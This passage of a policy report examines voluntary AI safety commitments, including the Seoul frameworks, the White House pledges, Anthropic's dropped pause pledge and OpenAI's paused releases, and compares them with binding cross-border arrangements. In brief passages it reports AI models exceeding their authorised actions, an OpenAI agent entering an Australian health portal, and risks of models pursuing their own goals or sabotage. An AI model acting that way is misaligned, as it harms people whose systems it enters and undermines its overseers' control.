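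Companies share such details more readily with a small group that keeps them confidential, but this leaves out governments, the public and other developers. The forum is not a regulator, so it does not license models or fine members that break their promises. Because its members are rivals, competition law limits what they can agree on, especially about when to release products.

### The Dumfries House Principles

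In September 2026, King Charles III brought together AI executives and other experts at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that holds conferences on international affairs, then ran confidential discussions and drafted ten principles. It published them on 4 December, the day the king held a reception at Buckingham Palace.

Reports differ on whether companies signed the principles. LaCasse calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists no signatories and describes people from these companies and Amazon as contributing participants. Someone who helps to draft a principle has not necessarily committed their employer to it. George Osborne of OpenAI "welcomed" the principles, which is also weaker than promising to follow them.

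The principles are much more general than the White House Accord. The table lists their main ideas and how well an outsider could check whether a company follows them.

| Principle | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| AI is an essential engine of human progress | No. This is a belief about AI and asks nothing of a company |
| Developers should be prudent at the frontier | Only if the company has said in advance which risks would make it wait |
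| AI should serve people and the environment | Partly. Energy and water use are measurable, but there is no target |
| Humans should stay accountable and in control | Partly. An inspector could ask who is responsible for a model and test whether that person can shut it down |
| AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" | Partly. Testers can measure how often a model misleads users, but there is no pass mark |
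| People should share AI's benefits and burdens fairly | Hardly, without an agreed measure of fairness |
| AI should create opportunities in work and education | Hardly. Statistics on jobs and schools rarely show what one company caused |

Some of the detailed wording is firmer. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes a statement that developers and those who deploy their models "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". A law could use similar wording, since courts often decide what was foreseeable, but the statement alone gives an injured person no right to compensation.

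According to Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026), which cites the Guardian, the principles also state that absolute limits on biological weapons, autonomous replication (AI systems copying themselves without human help) and attacks on critical systems will require an international agreement. This weakens the case for leaving everything to companies, because company participants helped write a voluntary text which states that the worst dangers require more than voluntary action.

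The principles offer values for judging later decisions. The Ditchley Foundation did not intend them to prescribe a system of regulation, so it would be unfair to criticise them for lacking an inspectorate. But as a commitment they add little to the accord, which at least includes a specific step for companies, hiring someone.

### When the company judges its own promise

The main objection to company-led commitments is that the company making a promise also decides whether the promise has been kept. The company writes the rule, picks the auditor and can change the rule when following it becomes expensive. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, told Hürriyet Daily News that voluntary frameworks are not enough and that governments need the power to block dangerous releases. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability and regulation,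 according to Duball, because the public suffers the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions.

Supporters can reply that the accord addresses this with outside auditors and independent directors. Companies in other industries also choose and pay their auditors, and investors still rely on the results. But American accounting firms largely policed themselves until the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress then created a public board to inspect auditors, made independent directors responsible for hiring them, and threatened executives with prison for knowingly certifying false accounts. Listed companies also have to publish their auditor's opinion. The accord's auditors and board committee lack the legal backing that makes their counterparts in financial auditing more trustworthy.

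Supporters can also point out that existing law punishes some broken promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that falsely advertised an independent audit would risk legal action. Investors in a listed developer could sue over a misleading statement. These remedies work best for precise promises, because a regulator can prove that a company had no auditor much more easily than it can prove that its controls were not "robust". Enforcement also depends on the government of the day. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

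Reputation is another incentive. Companies that buy AI services do not want a model that attacks their suppliers, and they can switch to a competitor. But customers can punish only the failures they hear about. In 2023, seven companies promised the Biden White House that their products would be safe (Federal Times, *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards*, 2023), but this did not end the demand for new pledges.

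Companies could answer much of the objection themselves by letting auditors publish what they find. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research partly allows this, but the accord does not require the other five signatories to do the same.

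## Have AI companies kept their promises?

A voluntary commitment helps other countries only if companies keep it when doing so becomes expensive. Outsiders can check some of the promises AI developers have made since 2023. Developers have mostly kept the easy, visible ones, such as publishing a policy. Their record on holding back dangerous models is shorter and harder to judge.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

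The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul Commitments on 21 May 2024. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the commitments would ensure that the leading companies provided "transparency and accountability". Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, welcomed the commitments but said regulation would have to accompany them.

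Under the full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promises to assess a frontier model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It also promises to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to monitor how close its models come to them. It may develop or deploy a model further only if it judges the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. "In the extreme", it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risk that low.

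Suppose a company decides that none of its models should help someone with basic biology training make a weapon. If tests show that a new model can do this, the company has to add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers. If the filters fail too often, the company must not release the model.

Each company also promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025.

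The text leaves the companies a lot of discretion. They choose their own thresholds, with advice from their home governments "as appropriate", and decide for themselves whether a model has crossed one. A comment in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* pointed out in 2024 that the text does not settle where the thresholds lie or whether the safeguards are good enough, although both are crucial. The companies also said their approaches might evolve, and that they would publish their reasons for any changes.

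### Who published a framework

Four more companies later joined: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has also been one of OpenAI's outside assessors since November 2026.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit. Naver and Magic published theirs later in 2024. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI followed in February 2025, as the deadline arrived, but xAI published only a draft and did not release the final version until August. NVIDIA was probably late too. An early version of METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included Amazon's framework and xAI's draft but nothing from NVIDIA. NVIDIA may have had little time, since the UK government's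 *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added new signatories only three days before the deadline.

Counts of the companies that never published a safety framework differ slightly. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, name six: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight, including all three Chinese signatories. The two extra companies are almost certainly IBM and Samsung. IBM summarised its existing AI governance, but METR does not treat that summary as a framework for severe risks. Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices, and METR lists it separately.

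Missing the deadline had no formal consequence. Mistral had still not published a framework in December 2025, yet 11 months later it signed the Paris Call, which contains new promises about transparency.

Even companies that met the deadline drew some criticism. The Midas Project, an American group that monitors AI companies, tracked the 16 original signatories and found that most, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had missed at least one part of the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

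### What the frameworks contain

A company keeps the Seoul promise only if its framework covers what the signatories agreed to cover. METR checked the 12 frameworks for common elements. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight for halting its development. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all three. By this measure, fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had put the core of the Seoul process in writing by the end of 2025.

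METR recorded whether each element was present. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, tried to grade how firm and detailed each framework was. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the company's decisions. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject and 100% if it met the highest standard. "We will" scored higher than "we may consider". One researcher initially scored governance and another scored the other three areas, then two others reviewed all the scores.

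| Company | When it published | Conditions for halting, according to METR | Score from Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before Seoul | Development and deployment | 34% |
| OpenAI | Before Seoul | Development and deployment | 33% |
| G42 | February 2025 | Development and deployment | 24% |
| Meta | February 2025 | Development and deployment | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Before Seoul | Development and deployment | 20% |
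| Amazon | February 2025 | Deployment only | 18% |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Development and deployment | 18% |
| NVIDIA | Probably after the deadline | Development only | 16% |
| xAI | Draft February 2025, final August 2025 | Deployment only | 16% |
| Magic | 2024 | Development only | 11% |
| Naver | 2024 | Deployment only | 10% |
| Cohere | February 2025 | Neither | 8% |

The scoring criteria come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have managed serious risks for decades. They are far stricter than the Seoul text, so a score of 20% does not mean that a company kept a fifth of its Seoul promise. A fairer target may be 54%, three times the median of 18%. A company would score 54% if it copied the best provision any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion.

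The graders were not entirely independent. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third, and one of the study's authors, Siméon Campos, had led the work behind the criteria. The graders published their reasons for all 780 individual scores, so readers can check them. Rankings also depend on what graders count. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%, because it looked at a company's wider safety work as well as its framework.

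Under the Seoul text, an observer should be able to tell whether a model has breached a threshold, but all 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept in terms that outsiders could verify. They tended to use words such as "severe" without defining them. Scores were even lower for safeguards against losing control of a model, with a median of 6%. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

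### Frameworks that became weaker

Stelling and colleagues also compared successive versions of two frameworks. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised that outside experts would test its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted copies of its publications. It also removed specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. xAI had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's abilities and test results.

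Google DeepMind made its thresholds less precise. One had covered models that could substantially speed up AI research, for example by doubling its 2020–2024 pace. The next version of the policy referred only to "historical rates". This version also let the company decide whether to deploy a model based partly on how much risk it would add to the risk from competitors' models. If every developer reasons this way, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them.

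The Seoul signatories promised to publish their reasons for changing their rules, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. If Stelling and colleagues are right, both companies broke that promise. The companies may still have had good reasons, such as a rule that worked badly, and the weaker wording does not prove that their practices weakened.

### The White House commitments of 2023

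The Seoul text also lists eight "current best practices", which closely follow eight promises that companies had made to the Biden White House. Seven companies made them in July 2023, eight more joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The promises covered testing by people who try to make a model misbehave (red-teaming), information sharing, security for model weights, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, labels for AI-generated content, public reporting, research on social risks, and work on society's greatest challenges.

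*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. One question was whether a company had an insider threat programme to catch employees who might steal a model. A company earned a point when its own public documents showed that the answer was yes. The evidence went up to 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

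| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The companies' average score was 53%. The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September signatories 45%, although both groups had signed more than 15 months earlier. The July companies may have signed first because they already did much of what the White House wanted.

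Results varied even more by topic. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated images and sound, but half of them received some of these points automatically because they made no models that generate either. The eight that made such models averaged 84%. Across all companies, the average for rewarding people who report flaws was 34%, and half the companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

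Security for model weights had the lowest average, which Wang and colleagues give as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure fits their other results. Eleven companies scored zero and three scored two-thirds, which leaves Google and Amazon with one-third each, for an average of 16.7%.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Companies had promised to publish such evidence only under the commitment on public reporting, and some had good reasons not to. Describing exactly how a company guards its weights could help a thief. Nvidia may have excellent security that its documents do not mention, and another company may ignore its own detailed policy. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions worked against the same goal. Meta earned its point on child protection for working with child-safety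 groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

Public documents also cannot show what a company would have done without the promise. Every company earned the point for reporting its models' capabilities, but companies also report capabilities to advertise. Researchers would need to know what each company had planned before it signed to separate the two motives, and the White House never asked for that information. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report after six months on what they did to meet each promise.

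### Reports under the Hiroshima Process

The G7 has come closer to that recommendation. Through its Hiroshima Process, named after the host city of its 2023 summit, it agreed a code of conduct with 11 recommended actions for developers of advanced AI. Wang and colleagues note that companies have not signed this code the way they signed some national commitments. Instead, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened a voluntary reporting scheme in February 2025. Companies answer a common questionnaire on topics such as risk assessment, security and governance, and the OECD publishes their answers.

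Twenty organisations reported in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies. Reporting is voluntary, so a developer that does not take part has not broken a promise. The participants all answered the same questions, which makes their reports easier to compare than safety frameworks of different lengths and designs. But the OECD does not audit or score the answers. A report can show that a company has no policy on a subject, but not that the company follows the policies it describes.

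### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The studies of frameworks and public documents mostly assess what companies wrote. Anthropic's case better shows what happens when a promise becomes hard to keep. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first safety framework of this kind.

Anthropic carried out an important part of its policy. In May 2025, it activated stricter safeguards against misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop these safeguards. It also admitted to small failures in the policy's first year, when one round of tests was three days late and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it doubled the time allowed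 between tests to six months.

The pledge to pause was harder to keep. Anthropic had described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed that pledge when it took effect on 24 February. The company argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

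The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and this commitment ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. In other circumstances, Anthropic may pause but has not promised to.

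According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outside observers consider this a broken promise. Others think the pledge was never unconditional. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, points to a footnote that let Anthropic loosen its rules because of competitors. In 2023, this applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could loosen its rules if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic let people believe the pledge was binding.

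Anthropic says it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals moved ahead. By that account, it withdrew the promise before it had to keep it. But on 10 February 2026, two weeks before its new policy, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached a threshold for automating AI research. Reaching the threshold would have required the company to explain how it had reduced the risk from models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic admitted that it was becoming hard to confidently rule out that the threshold had been reached, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. The new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one.

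The Seoul text makes no exception for a company whose competitors are careless. Anthropic could reply that the signatories reserved the right to change their approaches. It also published its reasons at length, which satisfies the promise to explain. It is less clear that the right to change an approach to managing risk includes the right to drop the promise not to proceed, and no court or committee has the authority to decide.

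Williams and Freund reacted badly to the change to Anthropic's policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy, and thought the pledge to pause gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. The new policy keeps the existing safeguards and requires a report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months. But Williams and Freund worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the extra reporting, and they expect a report of unacceptable risk to attract less attention than a broken pledge to pause.

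### OpenAI releases one model and shelves another

OpenAI's framework gave the company more freedom from the start. The 2025 version, which METR quotes, has two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI promised not to deploy such a model until it had sufficiently minimised those risks. A model at the Critical level could create an unprecedented kind of threat, and for these models OpenAI also promised safeguards during development.

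On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and OpenAI said it would limit the full capabilities to a small group of testers.

The release did not, on its face, break the 2025 framework, which allowed OpenAI to deploy a Critical model with sufficient safeguards. OpenAI had also paused internal work on Astra in August where it did not meet stricter controls, which fits the promise about development. The framework's weak point is the requirement that safeguards be sufficient, because outsiders can confirm that OpenAI added restrictions but have no agreed standard for deciding whether they were enough. Stelling and colleagues quote the framework as making OpenAI's leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including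 accepting residual risks".

OpenAI then held back more than its framework clearly required. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It paused again in September, and late that month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

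The 2025 framework tracked three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model's tendency to exceed its authority was not one of them, although it makes strong hacking skills more dangerous. The framework might therefore have required OpenAI to add safeguards to GPT-6.1 Astra, but it did not plainly forbid the release. OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. One of its agents had already entered an Australian health portal, and another such incident could have led to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers.

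Anthropic had also already dropped its pledge to pause when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. These decisions are good evidence that developers will give up some revenue when they see a danger in their own models, even if they haven't promised to. They don't show whether a developer would pause for a year while losing customers to a rival.

### Did signing make a difference?

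The timing of the frameworks is the best evidence that the Seoul signatures mattered. Six companies published theirs in February 2025, nearly nine months after the Seoul summit. The deadline and the attention around the Paris summit probably explain this timing. Two large developers that did not sign, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had published no framework by the end of 2025. However, companies that wanted to publish may have been more willing to sign.

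Signing the Seoul commitments can explain much less of what the leading developers did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written frameworks before the summit, so it cannot have caused them to start. It may have made the frameworks harder to abandon altogether, but it did not prevent Google DeepMind from making its thresholds vaguer or Anthropic from dropping its pledge.

The law now gives many of these companies a stronger reason to publish a framework. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it is not yet clear what counts as a violation. The EU's code of practice also requires its signatories to give regulators a framework. If a company keeps its framework from now on, that will be weaker evidence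 that its Seoul commitment is working.

Anthropic has treated its legal duties differently from its voluntary promises. In December 2025, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its duties under these laws. Two months later, it rewrote its voluntary policy and removed the pledge to pause. It did not need permission from the British or South Korean government, or from any other company that had signed in Seoul.

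The most important decision is whether to stop, and the record so far suggests that companies make it more out of self-interest than because of the international commitments they signed. OpenAI paused after failures in its own systems, and Anthropic dropped its pledge because of what its competitors might do. The Seoul commitments set a date for companies to publish a document, and most published one, but the commitments included no shared threshold for stopping and no assurance that rivals would stop too.

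## Can a company be legally bound across borders?

Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause because nobody outside the company had a legal right to enforce it. Companies already owe enforceable duties to international bodies, foreign regulators and even foreign trade unions, usually under a contract or a statute, so such a right can be created without settling whether companies have international legal personality. How reliably companies meet these duties depends largely on what they would lose by abandoning them.

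### Vaccine makers and the World Health Organization

In early 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus with the World Health Organization (WHO). It objected that foreign companies could turn the samples into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. After long negotiations, the WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. The framework is not a treaty, but *A roadmap to equity in pandemic preparedness, prevention and response* explains that it creates binding contracts. A company that receives virus samples from the WHO's laboratory network has to sign one.

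The WHO's original model contract offers vaccine manufacturers six options, of which they must choose at least two. For example, they can donate at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine to the WHO as they produce it, reserve the same share at affordable prices, or license their technology to manufacturers in developing countries. The WHO can negotiate the percentages between 5% and 20%. Disputes go to binding arbitration, but the parties must still agree on the governing law, liability and termination.

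By July 2026, the WHO had signed 17 of these supply contracts, according to *Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response* by Rawlings, Kim and Huvos (2026), who all work at the WHO. The 17 companies would make an estimated 87% of the world's pandemic influenza vaccine, and the contracts give the WHO about 11% of the total. In the best case, that is 940 million doses in the first year. Most H5N1 vaccines would probably require two doses, so the WHO could protect about 470 million people, or 6% of the world's population.

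The contracts are untested, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009. Governments may be a bigger obstacle than the companies. Rawlings and colleagues acknowledge that the contracts are subject to national export rules. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* (Marsden and Mazur, 2025) reports that 104 countries banned or limited exports of vaccines and their raw materials during the COVID-19 pandemic. (Marsden works for Sanofi, a vaccine manufacturer.) A company could have the WHO's doses ready and be unable to ship them. Arbitration would not help much, since an export ban would probably excuse the company from delivering.

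The WHO may also be losing bargaining power with the companies, and *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* reports doubts about whether it ever had as much as negotiators expected. A company must sign a contract when it receives physical samples, but companies can increasingly design vaccines from a virus's genetic sequence, which laboratories often publish online.

Governments are now trying to extend the system to other pathogens, but they disagree about the contracts. More than 80 states proposed standard contracts in December 2025 (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). The EU and other industrialised countries warned that imposing full obligations from the earliest stages of research could slow research, burden small companies and drive users away. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline. As of November 2026, they were aiming for May 2027 (WHO, 2026,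 *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

Vaccine makers signed because they needed something the WHO's network had. No international body has anything comparable to offer a frontier developer. Governments could create such an incentive, for instance by requiring an international body's approval for large purchases of AI chips. A weaker incentive would be access to secret information about weapons and cyberattacks, which developers could use to test their models.

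### The seabed company that found another regulator

Contracts for exploring the deep seabed come closer to what many people want for AI. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea puts minerals beyond national waters under the International Seabed Authority. A company that wants to explore for them needs a contract with the Authority and a state to sponsor it. The sponsoring state has to supervise the company. The Authority can impose penalties and, for serious and persistent violations, suspend or terminate the contract. Either party can take a dispute to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of an international tribunal in Hamburg.

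The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has two subsidiaries with such contracts. Nauru sponsors one, Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI), and Tonga sponsors the other, Tonga Offshore Mining (TOML). According to Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority*, the contracts date from 2011 and 2012, and each covers about 75,000 square kilometres of a Pacific region rich in nodules containing copper, manganese and nickel. The contracts allow exploration but not commercial mining. The Authority has been drafting rules for mining since 2014 and has not finished them.

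The United States never joined the convention. Gibson Dunn's *US Moves to Reduce Deep-Sea Mining Permit Times Under New NOAA Rule* explains that the country licenses its own companies through the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) under a 1980 statute. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up these permits. Within days, The Metals Company applied for one through an American subsidiary, which had no contract with the Authority.

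The Authority could act only against NORI and TOML. It opened an inquiry into whether they had broken their contracts, which require them to respect the convention, as A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026) describes. The two companies then sued the Authority, claiming that the inquiry was unfair and violated their contractual rights. These were the first contentious cases brought before the chamber, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026).

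The chamber issued interim orders in July 2026, and PINA's *ITLOS issues landmark ruling backing Nauru, Tonga Seabed Mining contractors* (2026) reported them as a victory for the companies. These orders protect the parties' positions until the final judgment but do not decide who is right. Later that month, the Authority extended NORI's exploration contract and again delayed its mining rules, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. The Metals Company therefore kept an international contract while it pursued an American permit.

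The Metals Company may soon have its US permit to mine the seabed. NOAA found that the company's application met all the requirements of US law (Canadian Mining Journal, *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*). Conservation groups sued NOAA on 30 September 2026, alleging that it had withheld documents the public was entitled to see (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). On 9 November the company said it expected NOAA's decision by mid-December, and its shares rose 13% that morning (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

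Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes growing legal risks for companies that mine under US authority. Parties to the convention have promised not to recognise mineral rights claimed outside it, so the company could have trouble processing or selling its metal in those countries. These risks may yet make the international contract worth keeping, but they did not stop the company from applying for an American permit.

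An AI contract could fail in the same way. If only OpenAI's Irish subsidiary signed, the American parent could still train any model it liked. The contract would have to cover the whole corporate group, including future subsidiaries. Even then, a developer could abandon the contract if a powerful state offered it permission on easier terms.

### Intelsat's two agreements

Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites, dealt with states and companies in separate agreements. *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* (Pelton, 2025) tells its early history. Under the permanent arrangements that took effect in 1973, governments signed a treaty setting out the organisation's purpose and structure. Each government then signed a separate operating agreement or chose a telecommunications entity to sign it.

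In many countries that entity was the state telephone authority. The American signatory was Comsat, a private company that Congress had authorised in 1962 and that had sold shares to the public and to telephone companies. The signatories paid for the satellites in proportion to their use. A signatory that failed to pay could lose its rights in the organisation, and legal disputes went to arbitration. National law still governed relations between a company and the government that had chosen it, so the US government could give Comsat instructions without anyone else's approval.

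Companies had real but limited power in this system. Votes on Intelsat's board depended on investment, but no signatory could normally cast more than 40% of them. Each state had one vote in a separate assembly, and only states could amend the treaty. The arrangement lasted until 2001, when the members, facing private competitors, turned Intelsat into an ordinary company.

MacAskill and Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, propose a similar organisation to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. They consider Intelsat a better model than the usual comparisons, the Manhattan Project and CERN, because AGI would be a general-purpose technology with mainly commercial uses. In a later proposal, MacAskill suggests that a joint project should have a monopoly on developing AGI, in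 law or in practice, and should make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. The idea is still at an early stage, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of the work as part of a line of research that the organisation does not currently plan to continue.

Smaller countries could use the two-agreement structure without aiming for a monopoly. In November 2025, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at several universities and institutes called on mid-sized economies to pool their computing infrastructure, data and talent, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025). France and Canada could sign a treaty to do this and choose Mistral and Cohere to sign an operating agreement. The companies would have binding duties and a say in running the project but no vote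 on the treaty, which would answer much of the objection to letting companies sign as governments' equals.

Intelsat's structure would be harder to apply to the leading American developers. Congress set up Comsat to take part in a global satellite system, whereas OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are established rivals that would have to share their most valuable product. Comsat's duties also mostly concerned money and satellites, so Intelsat is little help in deciding what a safety rule should contain. Any developer that stayed outside the project would still need national regulation.

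### Trade unions take clothing brands to arbitration

A binding agreement need not involve a government. In April 2013, Rana Plaza, a garment factory building near Dhaka, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Within weeks, foreign clothing brands began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with trade unions, including two global federations based in Switzerland, IndustriALL and UNI. According to Covington (2018), the law firm that later represented the federations, about 200 brands from over 20 countries signed, with more than 1,600 suppliers.

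Each brand promised to make its suppliers repair dangerous factories by fixed deadlines. It also had to negotiate prices and other terms that let the suppliers afford the repairs. If a committee of brands and unions could not settle a dispute, either side could take it to binding arbitration. National courts could then enforce the award under the 1958 New York Convention, which requires them to respect most foreign arbitral awards.

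The two federations brought cases against two brands in 2016, alleging that the brands had not made their suppliers fix hazards in time. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties* (2018) gives the timeline. The arbitrators decided in September 2017 that they could hear the claims. The first brand settled in December and the second in January, two months before the hearing. Both cases formally ended in July 2018, after the brands had done what they promised in the settlements.

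The second brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, according to IndustriALL. Of this, $2 million went towards repairs at more than 150 factories, an average of at most about $13,000 each, and $300,000 went to a fund for supporting workers. The unions never obtained a ruling on whether either brand had broken the agreement. The arbitrators also kept the brands' names secret, so customers could not punish the brands.

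Still, two private organisations made foreign companies answer for safety in a third country without help from any of the companies' governments. The clearest limit was that some companies did not sign. Walmart, Gap and other North American retailers set up a separate programme in 2013, partly because they worried about legal liability under the Accord. The companies that most need such an agreement may refuse to join if it is strict enough to enforce.

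The Paris Call has no arbitration clause. With one, signatories such as SaferAI could bring claims against OpenAI or Anthropic, but the clause would be of little use while the Call's promises are so vague. Claimants would also need money for lawyers and a way to learn about breaches. The unions could get information from factory workers. For AI, the nearest equivalents are whistleblowers and outside assessors, and an agreement would have to protect their right to pass on what they know.

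### Oil spills and compulsory insurance

Under a liability treaty, states agree to make companies pay for the damage they cause. The best-known example followed the wreck of the tanker *Torrey Canyon* off Cornwall in 1967. The ship flew the Liberian flag and belonged to a company in Bermuda, which made it hard to claim compensation for the oil on British and French beaches. British officials eventually managed to pursue the owner by arresting a sister ship in Singapore.

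States adopted a convention on liability for oil pollution in 1969 and replaced it with a stronger version in 1992. The convention makes the registered owner of a tanker liable for pollution damage even if the owner was not negligent, with a few exceptions such as war. Victims sue in the country where the damage occurred, and courts in other member states must recognise the judgment. In return, the treaty caps the owner's liability according to the size of the ship, unless the owner caused the damage intentionally or recklessly.

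Any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must have insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. Member countries must make sure that every such tanker using their ports is insured, wherever it is registered. Shipowners from non-member countries therefore have to comply to trade with member countries. This requirement solved much of the problem of unwilling home states, because few tanker owners can afford to avoid every member's ports.

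A second treaty created a fund for damage above the owner's cap. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea pay into this fund. Together, the owner's insurance and the fund now provide up to about $280 million for one spill. Some countries have joined a third layer that provides more.

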